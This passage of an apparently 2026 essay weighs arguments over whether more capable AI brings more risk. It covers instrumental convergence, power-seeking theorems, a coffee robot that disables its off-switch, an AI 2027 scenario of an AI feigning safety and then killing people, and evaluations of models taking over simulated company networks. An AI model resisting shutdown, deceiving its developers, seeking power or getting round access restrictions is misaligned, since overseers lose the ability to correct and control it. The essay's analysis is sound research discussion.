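| Tries 4 random settings and keeps the best | 20 units |
| Tries 99 random settings and keeps the best | 1 unit |
| Finds the best possible setting | None |

The danger comes from combining a strong search with an incomplete objective. While the controller's objective omits clean water, every improvement in its search makes the river more polluted, which contradicts the claim that greater capability gives no reason to expect greater risk. If the owner adds clean water to the objective, a better controller is better for the river too.

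Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. In his example, a robot is considering a hotel for its owner, and the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to +60. If the robot books at once, the average value is +10. If it asks first, there is a 40 per cent chance that she refuses, worth 0, and a 60 per cent chance that she accepts, worth +30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or +18. The robot has this reason to let her stop it only because it is uncertain what she wants. The calculation assumes that the owner judges her own interests correctly, and nobody has shown how to give a large AI system this kind of uncertainty reliably.

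### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Nick Bostrom argued in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) that we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to recognise a foolish objective and drop it. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The drug-discovery model that could search for either medicines or nerve agents is a modest example. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce.

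*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that some intermediate steps are useful for very different final goals. Steve Omohundro, another computer scientist, illustrated it in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) with a robot that only plays chess. Unless its designers take precautions, he argued, it will resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. Bostrom's list of steps that would help with almost any goal includes staying in operation, keeping the same goal, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources.

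In Bostrom's story of the paperclip maximiser, as Skeptic retells it, a machine designed to make paperclips runs out of raw material and uses whatever atoms are nearby, including those in people. The machine's silly goal illustrates orthogonality, and its taking of atoms illustrates instrumental convergence. Bostrom meant the story as a thought experiment, and it isn't evidence that anybody will build such a machine.

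### The conclusion Yudkowsky and Soares draw

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reached a far stronger conclusion in 2025 and made it the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" means a superintelligence, an AI better than humans at nearly every mental task, built with anything like present methods. Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the book became a bestseller.

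Yudkowsky and Soares go beyond Russell's problem of writing a good objective. They argue that a system might not adopt even a perfect objective, because developers train a model until its outputs look right and don't know what it will pursue in new circumstances. They compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants but produced humans who use contraception and eat sweeteners that contain no energy. They expect a superintelligence to have similarly unintended preferences and to find that people are in the way of satisfying them. They also think developers will get only one try, because nobody would survive a failure.

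The evolutionary comparison is good evidence that training can produce unintended preferences, but weaker evidence about how far they will stray, since most people still love their children. Developers can also deliberately test and retrain a model many times before releasing it, which evolution could not do. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a model's good behaviour while it is weak is little evidence of what it would do once nobody could stop it. That may be true, but it makes their prediction very hard to check beforehand. The journalist Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Soares, thought he was too pessimistic about the technology and surprisingly optimistic that governments would prevent anyone from building it.

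### Whether a machine needs a motive

In a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He wrote that AI didn't evolve to struggle for survival, and that it has no goals and doesn't want anything because it isn't alive. He argued that it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the related argument that AI never acquired the survival instinct behind the human urge to dominate, because it never had to evolve. In a passage reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly attributes the fear that AI will take over to confusing intelligence with a will to power, "two traits that just happened to come bundled in Homo sapiens".

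Pinker is using something very like the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a machine's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. If that is right, a clever machine need not seek to rule us, but it need not care about us either, so we can't use the thesis to choose between optimism and fear.

A chess program isn't alive, but it pursues checkmate in the only sense that matters to its opponent, because it selects moves that lead there and adjusts when the opponent interferes. A toaster has one way to make toast and can't look for another. Wiener had already complained in *Progress and Entropy* that words such as "life" and "purpose" were "grossly inadequate to precise scientific thinking". Pinker himself credits Wiener with explaining purposes and goals through feedback and control, and on that explanation a machine doesn't have to be alive to have a goal.

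Living things can cause enormous harm without any wish to dominate. A Noema essayist points out that plants diversified rapidly in the Late Devonian period and changed the atmosphere, which may have helped cause a mass extinction of about three-quarters of all species. The essayist uses this to deny that extinctions are contests for dominance in which the more intelligent species wins. That is a good point against films about robot uprisings, but the plants' lack of ambition did not protect other species.

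A machine does not need a survival instinct to protect itself. Russell made this point against LeCun in an online argument in 2019, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing, and there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody switches it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch, so it disables the switch.

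LeCun replied that only an incompetent designer would leave out safeguards. He is right that a safeguard can work in this example. If disabling the switch carries a penalty of 0.05, the robot scores 0.95 by disabling it, which is less than it scores by leaving it alone. But if the chance of a switch-off rises to 10 per cent, leaving it alone scores only 0.90, and the robot disables it again. The designer could set a much larger penalty, but it would still cover only the forms of interference she had thought of. The robot might instead lock the door to the room containing the switch. Designers can probably solve this for a coffee robot, but it is much harder for a system that can make plans they wouldn't think of.

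Pinker's better argument is that no technologically sophisticated society would build a system that pursued paperclips and ignored everything else, which he calls "artificially stupid", and put it in charge. This is convincing about paperclips. Today's language models learn from human writing, and they usually understand that someone who asks for paperclips doesn't want the office dismantled to make them. But a machine doesn't have to be single-minded to do harm. The factory controller could balance 20 goals and still pollute the river if clean water wasn't among them. A machine could also understand what people want and not act on it, just as a tax adviser may know exactly what a law was meant to achieve and still use the loophole.

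### What Pinker accepted in 2026

Pinker restated his view in September 2026 in an open letter in the magazine *Quillette*, after declining a challenge from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander to debate AI in public. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, he said that doomsday scenarios such as the paperclip maximiser rest on confusing intelligence with the desire to dominate. He also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly.

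Pinker does take seriously the risks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate constraints. He wants careful safety engineering based on independent oversight, accountability and human control. This is a considerable concession to the argument that AI is dangerous whatever its makers intend. If AI agents could do harm only when they wanted to dominate people, and none ever wanted to, nobody would need to constrain them.

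Alexander, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20 per cent, wasn't satisfied. In his reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he accused Pinker of repeatedly doubting that the next generation of models would be more intelligent than the last. Both want stronger safety work, and they still disagree mostly about the probability of catastrophe.

### Whether most goals lead to power

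Some philosophers accept that machines can have goals but doubt that those goals will lead them to seek power. Their objection is harder to answer than Andreessen's, because they accept everything in the reply about the chess program.

Supporters of instrumental convergence can cite "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which proves that in certain simplified environments, keeping options open is the best policy for most possible goals. Suppose an agent can turn left, which leads to one final outcome, or right, which lets it choose among three. If we know nothing about its goal, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest, so there is a 75 per cent chance that it turns right. If the outcome on the left is being switched off, the agent does best to avoid it under most goals.

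J. Dmitri Gallow tested this kind of reasoning in "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), using decision theory to work out what a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more options later. He found no general tendency towards the other steps on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the tendencies he did find "at best weakly support" the prediction of catastrophe.

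An agent can also tend towards a move and still be very unlikely to make it. Suppose the agent has 100 possible first moves, of which 99 lead to a single outcome each and one leads to a choice among three. If all 102 outcomes are equally likely, the move that keeps options open is three times as likely as any other single move, but its probability is still only 3 in 102, or about 3 per cent.

David Thorstad, in "What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show" (2024), argues that the leading mathematical results on power-seeking face five challenges. He has also stressed the difference between showing that power would be useful to an agent and showing that the agent would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Almost everyone would find an extra million dollars useful, but very few people rob banks, because they have other goals, expect to be caught, and mostly value their friends more than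 the money.

Picking goals at random is also a poor model of training. Developers select systems that seem helpful, which could make dangerous goals much rarer than they would be in a random draw. This selection could also make some dangerous goals more common, because companies want to sell agents that persist through long, difficult projects, and resources help with most such projects. Researchers can't determine by mathematics which effect is larger. They have to observe how trained systems behave when having more access or not being interrupted would help with a task.

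If Gallow and Thorstad are right, Yudkowsky and Soares lose much of their case for near-certain extinction. The four-step argument is unaffected, because none of its premises involves a drive for power. A thief can still misuse a copied model, and a factory controller can still pollute a river by pursuing the objective its owner gave it.

### Three readings of "self-evidently risky"

Matt Yglesias called the AI companies' plan to build superintelligence self-evidently risky. Calling the plan risky can mean that harm is possible, that the companies must show their systems are safe, or that catastrophe is likely. When people argue about the phrase, one side is often defending one of these claims while the other attacks a different one.

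Once we grant that the system would be capable, we need almost no evidence to establish that it could cause harm. Even people who reject the talk of extinction accept this. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* grants that AI "certainly can" be dangerous. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing supporters of technological progress, says that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage". In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, the AI expert Jerry Kaplan even says he can't categorically exclude that AI will wipe out humanity, though he ranks the danger with aliens landing tomorrow.

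Kaplan's comparison with aliens is a useful reminder that possibility alone justifies very little, since nobody builds defences against them. But several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence, while nobody is trying to bring aliens here.

It isn't self-evident that companies should have to provide the evidence that their systems are safe. We require safety studies for medicines and aircraft, but not for every new chair, because medicines and aircraft can kill many people before anyone notices a fault. To extend this rule to AI, we need evidence that a system could do severe harm and that the available tests can't rule it out. This is a moderate version of the precautionary principle, and a person can accept it while thinking the system will probably turn out to be safe.

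Andreessen objects that people who fear AI have no testable hypothesis and fall back on "You can't prove it won't happen!" He is right that demanding proof would be unreasonable, since nobody can prove that an aircraft will never crash. Regulators instead ask manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system is extremely improbable, which commonly means less than one per billion flight hours. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure for a powerful AI system. Some hypotheses are testable, though. Researchers can put a model in a simulated company, tell it that it is about to be replaced, and see whether it interferes. If it doesn't, that would be reassuring about that model in that situation, but less so about a more capable successor.

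The claim that catastrophe is likely needs by far the most evidence. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's complaint that people who expect catastrophe pile "one dubious assumption after another" into a chain of abstract reasoning. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out such a chain openly in "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" (2021), giving each step a probability that assumed the earlier ones had happened.

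| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI systems that plan and act | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good | 40% |
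| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Pinker is right that each doubtful step makes an outcome less probable, but only when the outcome needs every step. A model can be stolen or a river polluted if just one thing goes wrong, and adding more ways to fail raises the total probability of such harm.

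The result also depends heavily on the two estimates of 40 per cent. One concerns how difficult it is to train a system to pursue what its developers want, and the other whether a system that escaped control could overpower everyone who tried to stop it. If both were 80 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 21 per cent, close to Alexander's figure. If both were 10 per cent, it would be about 0.3 per cent.

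## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

Whether an AI that escaped control could overpower everyone who tried to stop it depends partly on how much power intelligence brings. A chess engine's skill gives it almost no power. Stockfish, a free program that runs on an ordinary phone, has a rating of about 3,600 on the lists for engines, while Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history, peaked at 2,882. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but if they were, Carlsen could expect to score between one and two points in 100 games. Yet nobody has any reason to fear Stockfish, whether or not it "wants" to win. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares dismissing that question as "between you and your dictionary".

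The chess engine Stockfish is harmless because its skill covers only chess, it has no connection to anything important, and it can do nothing except name a move. Changing only one of these conditions would make little difference. A chess engine connected to a bank's payment system would not be able to use it. A program that could handle banking but ran on an isolated computer could only print advice, which would do harm only if somebody followed it. In July 2022 a chess-playing robot in Moscow broke the finger of a seven-year-old opponent who had reportedly moved too soon. The robot's arm caused the injury, and a stronger chess program would not have made it worse.

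A system can also have power with hardly any intelligence. The 737 MAX's MCAS software followed a few simple rules, but Boeing had connected it to the tail, and it helped to cause two crashes. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* likewise argues that an unreliable AI system can do major harm if people give it access and authority without proper supervision.

A system's *power*, unlike its capability, depends on its circumstances. It is what the system can bring about with the connections, money and permissions it has, against whatever resistance it meets. Both sides can agree that the chess engine Stockfish has great skill and no power. They disagree about whether a system with much broader intelligence would also lack power.

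### What thinking alone can't find out

Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, objects that people who expect catastrophe treat intelligence as a quantity of power. They extrapolate it from animals to dull humans, clever humans, machines and finally omniscience. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

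The limit he describes can be severe. Suppose a drug project takes 12 months, three of them for thinking and nine for laboratory experiments. An AI that does the thinking 100 times as fast cuts the total to just over nine months. Making the AI a million times as fast would save less than another day.

But intelligence also helps in choosing experiments. If the AI chose so well that it needed only a third of the experiments, the project would take about three months, a quarter of the original time. Nobody knows how much experimenting good judgement can replace. It can't replace all of it, because a drug's effects after ten years take ten years to observe.

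Mathematics needs no laboratory, which may be one reason AI has advanced so fast there. GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander reports that an OpenAI model just beyond GPT-6 has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for which mathematicians had offered a million-dollar prize. If OpenAI's claim holds up, it is strong evidence against the expectation that machine reasoning would stop near the human level. It is much weaker evidence against Pinker's point about knowledge, because a proof requires no new facts about the physical world.

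Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, looked for the same kind of limit in how AI might cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. According to L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), they concluded that all three would require human action, and that even then an attacker would have to overcome "significant constraints". They did not rule out extinction. Vermeer calls predictions of it "prophecies" because they depend on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold.

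Some people rate AI's abilities highly but see little danger in it. In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the podcast host Prakash Narayanan says that AI may already be smarter than any individual human, but he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero" because many competitors are involved and somebody has to pay for every data centre. Jerry Kaplan also considers the danger low, although Mounk reports that he has argued that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist. The need for paying customers does restrain AI systems now, but it would restrain them much less if they could earn the money themselves, so it can't justify a probability of zero.

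### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the fullest account of how intelligence differs from power in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and point out that people gained most of theirs from technology rather than from better brains. They think we should worry less about how intelligent AI systems become than about how much power people give them.

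People can limit an AI system's power without making it less intelligent, by restricting what it can access, monitoring what it does, requiring approval for certain actions and installing fail-safes that stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should sit outside the model. A request to a model for a polite customer email looks the same whether it comes from a shop or a fraudster, but an email provider can filter suspicious messages and a bank can question an unusual transfer. They also expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, because hospitals, courts and factories change slowly. That would give institutions time to adapt.

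They have since limited the thesis. In November 2025 they published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves explosively. The two groups agreed that AI will behave as a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", roughly a system that could take over almost all human intellectual work. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be one if somebody built and deployed it in the near future. This qualification matters because Yudkowsky and Soares fear such a system. "AI as Normal Technology" is therefore a good argument about today's AI and its likely successors, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be safe.

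The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in September 2026 that material and political constraints limit what intelligence can do. A city, for instance, may know how to supply clean water and still fail to do it for decades, because pipes are expensive and some officials and contractors profit from the present arrangement. A cleverer plan would hardly help. Fukuyama nevertheless became more worried about AI. The two positions are consistent, because these constraints may delay AI's harms much less than its benefits. Building a water system takes the cooperation of thousands of people, but a single intruder with the right password might be able to shut one down.

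### Alexander's reply and the general factor

The dispute between Pinker and Alexander goes back to GPT-3. Aaronson, a computer scientist, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that in emails in 2022, Pinker was more impressed by the model's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. In his open letter to Pinker, Alexander says he needs no theory of intelligence beyond the fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no reason why it should do so just below human level.

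Alexander also defends the idea of a single scale. Test scores have a *general factor* when those who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so that a single number largely predicts how they do on each test. Psychologists find such a factor in human IQ tests, and Alexander cites studies that found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering.

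This is useful for forecasting but weaker as evidence that intelligence is one thing. If we tested children aged five to fifteen on vocabulary, arithmetic and the long jump, one factor would explain much of the variation, because older children are better at all three. Language models are similar, since newer ones have usually had more data and computing power. Separate mechanisms like those Pinker describes would also produce a general factor if developers improved them all together.

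Other writers reject the single scale. Mike Brock, in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 remark that "Intelligence is what the tests test", and argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. Richard Hanania suggests that this assumption comes partly from arguments about IQ, in which critics raised such bad objections to the general factor in humans that its defenders began to imagine one scale for every species and machine. The AI industry's language can be careless. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warning in November 2026 of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". It is unclear what measurement would show whether he was right.

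Alexander answers such objections by citing *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and several colleagues that pretends to refute the idea that machines could ever be larger than people. They argue that size isn't a single quantity, since a snake can be very long but only a few inches tall. "Bigger" is indeed vague when we compare a tall, thin man with a short, fat one, but a cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person. Alexander thinks "more intelligent" is likewise vague in close cases and clear in extreme ones.

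The parody is a good reply to the claim that no machine could be more intelligent than a person, but it doesn't show that a more intelligent machine would be more powerful. A cruise ship is much bigger than its captain, but the captain still decides where it goes.

Test scores are a poor measure of power too. An essayist in Persuasion points out that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, so a program that passes the exam may still be unable to practise law. Even among people, the link between intelligence and power is weak. A 2007 review by the sociologist Tarmo Strenze put the correlation between intelligence and income at about 0.2, so intelligence accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in income.

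Alexander's side can reasonably reply to the income figure that people differ far less from one another in intelligence than a superintelligence might differ from all of them. Similarly, height is a poor guide to which professional basketball player will score most, but a team of five-foot players would lose every game.

Uneven abilities are a more serious problem. Today's AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Alexander replies that if every ability keeps improving, even the weakest will eventually pass the human level. That may be true, but an AI's weakest ability could limit its control over the world for a long time. For example, an AI could surpass everyone at mathematics and persuasion but still need people to keep power stations running.

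### Gorillas, cats and accumulated culture

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell compares people who build machines more intelligent than themselves to gorillas. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now survive only where humans let them. Russell worries that humans could end up in the same position with the machines they build.

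Humans did not gain this position by individual intelligence alone. An unarmed person would lose a fight with a gorilla. For most of the past 200,000 years, people with brains much like ours did not threaten the gorilla's survival. It became precarious only when there were many people with guns and chainsaws. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning from others' example.

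The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who thinks accumulated culture explains most of human success, tells the story of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills. In 1861 they wasted away in the Australian interior while eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate safely because they knew how to prepare it. The explorers were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they lacked knowledge that had taken generations to build up.

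So the gorilla comparison is weak evidence that a single brilliant mind could dominate the world. It may still apply to AI, because AI systems can have the other advantages too. A language model learns from the written record of human culture, and an owner with enough chips can run a million copies of it at once. Culture has also made people far more powerful without making them omniscient. In *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), Aaronson tells Pinker that people today have "superpowers" by the standards of the past.

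A better objection to the comparison is that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips, repairs and permission to operate, whereas humans never depended on gorillas. Anyone who predicts that AI will take over has to explain how it would stop needing these things from people, or how it would get people to keep supplying them.

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski offers a counterexample in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could understand the cat perfectly, but his intelligence wouldn't help if the cat didn't want to go in. This illustrates the difference between intelligence and power well, though Hawking could have asked somebody else to pick up the cat. An AI system without a body could also get people to act for it by paying, persuading or deceiving them.

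### Why capable systems get access

People give a system access when they expect it to do something valuable with that access. Nobody connects the chess engine Stockfish to a bank, for example, because it would be useless there. A system's power therefore tends to grow with its capability, even if it never tries to acquire power.

Suppose a company saves $100 whenever an AI agent settles an insurance claim in place of an employee, and loses $2,000 whenever the agent makes a serious mistake. If it does so in 10 per cent of claims, it costs more than it saves, so the company doesn't give it access to the accounts. Once its error rate falls to 1 per cent, the company lets it settle all 10,000 of the year's claims. This is sensible because the company saves $1,000,000 and loses only $200,000. But the agent now makes 100 serious mistakes a year, whereas it made none before it improved.

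This is a problem for the decoupling claim, the view that more capability gives no reason to expect more risk. Each of the agent's decisions became safer, but the company responded to the improvement by letting it make far more of them. If customers or strangers bear part of the harm from its mistakes, the company will also give it access sooner than it should.

Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* by mocking one of the endings of *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped to write. In that ending, a superintelligent AI waits until its developers believe they have made it safe. It cures most diseases, ends poverty and raises share prices to about 20 times their present level. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. Pinker has good reason to be sceptical of such a detailed story. But the AI has factories and robots because people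 let it expand while it was making them rich, and that part of the story is much more believable than the ending. Wang's warning in November was also partly about people, since he said we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that institutions don't have to hand anything over. Aviation regulators demand far stronger evidence of safety than the insurance company did, and a bank can let an agent prepare payments without letting it send them. Such restrictions work if people keep them in place when they become expensive. When AECL built the Therac-25, it left out the mechanical interlocks of its older radiation machine because it trusted the software, and patients died. Managers can see a good safety record and conclude that they no longer need the safeguards behind it.

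### What evidence would separate the two views

Both views predict that a more capable system with more access can do more harm, so we can't use incidents in which both capability and access increased to decide which view is right. A better experiment would vary capability and access separately. Researchers could give an older and a newer model the same goal, one that can't be reached through permitted actions, and count how often each model reaches it anyway. The figures here are invented to show what each view predicts.

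| Model | Tightly restricted access | Wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1% | 30% |
| Newer model, if power comes mainly from access | 1% | 35% |
| Newer model, if intelligence can win access | 20% | 70% |

The column for restricted access matters most. If the newer model often succeeds there, it has found a way round the restrictions, and institutions can't rely on limiting the access they give it. If newer models keep failing there, Narayanan and Kapoor are right to put safety in the surrounding institutions. The restrictions would have to be as good as the ones companies use, because getting round weak restrictions proves little about a well-guarded system.

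Narayanan and Kapoor also made testable predictions. They expected that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both skills would help a system that was trying to gain power, so if AI clearly surpassed the best human teams at them, the case for separating intelligence from power would be weaker.

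Pinker's argument about knowledge implies that AI should speed up mathematics and programming much more than medicine or engineering, where people have to wait for experiments. If the time needed to develop a drug or build a factory fell as sharply as the time needed to find a proof, the need for observation and experiment would limit AI much less than he thinks.

AI research requires expensive experiments as well as thinking, so it is a useful test of the material limits. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If one step up takes ten times the resources, two steps take a hundred times. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises several arguments that such diminishing returns will prevent a runaway acceleration. One is an economic model by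 Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

Smith also reports contrary evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR studied unpublished data from Anthropic and found that faster growth in computing power could not explain why the company's progress sped up in late 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check the data, and the result relies on Anthropic's own measure of capability. If progress keeps accelerating for years while the supply of computing power grows steadily, material limits will look weaker than Fukuyama supposed. If progress slows whenever chips or electricity run short, whoever controls them will still have power over the AI.

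## What tests and incidents show about capability and harm in AI

A newer AI system may be able to do more harm than an older one without being more inclined to do it, and we can't infer from either fact whether more harm has occurred. Similarly, a locksmith's apprentice gets better at opening locks every year without becoming more inclined to burgle houses, and burglaries in his town may even fall while he is learning. People who argue about AI often treat capability, inclination and actual harm as one issue. Researchers learned a good deal about all three in 2026, and their findings differ for each.

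### Attacks on simulated networks

The clearest evidence about ability comes from computer security, because testers can build a target, let a model attack it and see how far it gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

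This network was an easy target because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder test called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger protections and no planted weaknesses for the model to find. On 1 December AISI announced that two models released in 2026 had got through. The test's builders had predicted that none released that year would, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

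| Test | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Claude Opus 4.6 | None in 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones, April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 in 10 |
| The Last Ones, May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 in 10 |
| The Last Ones, May | GPT-5.5 | 3 in 10 |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 in 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 in 12 |

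The difference between 3 and 6 successes in 10 attempts could easily be luck. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The December results are much harder to explain by chance. They are also relevant to the dispute about capability and power, since the older and newer models attacked the same network and only the newer ones took it over.

The December test had its own limits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was responding to the attack, and the network had none of the cloud services that most companies now use. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though they still had no passwords.

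Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help.

Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, found similar results when it compared Astra with Sol on real, current software and hardware (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of easy tasks and 30 per cent of medium ones, compared with 14 and 15 per cent for Sol, but it never succeeded against fully hardened targets.

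AISI also measures progress with shorter hacking tasks, graded by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of those, so the test could no longer measure how good they were.

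Developers may not have intended any of this. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks the ability to attack networks increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and independent work. If so, a company that trains a model to program better also makes it better at attacking networks. Anyone who rejects the decoupling claim has to describe a mechanism like this, and it is stronger evidence than any single score.

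The same model is also better at finding flaws for people to repair, and owners who repair them quickly may benefit overall. They may have little time to do so, since Haigh expects models that anybody can download to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, based on AISI's finding that such models are four to six months behind the best ones.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

An AI system can carry out a computer attack by itself, but a person still has to handle the cells in a biology laboratory. Critics of the drug-discovery study raised this sort of obstacle when they said that a list of poisons isn't enough to poison someone.

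Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured how much AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus that doctors use in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

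Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The result is very uncertain because so few people finished. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The trial would probably have failed to detect even a doubling.

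Progress on individual steps suggests that AI helped a little. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached that step. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

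The models often supplied wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial is good evidence that, in 2025, help from a model with high scores on biology tests did not make novices competent in the laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are more than a year newer, and it does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

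### How companies use capability thresholds

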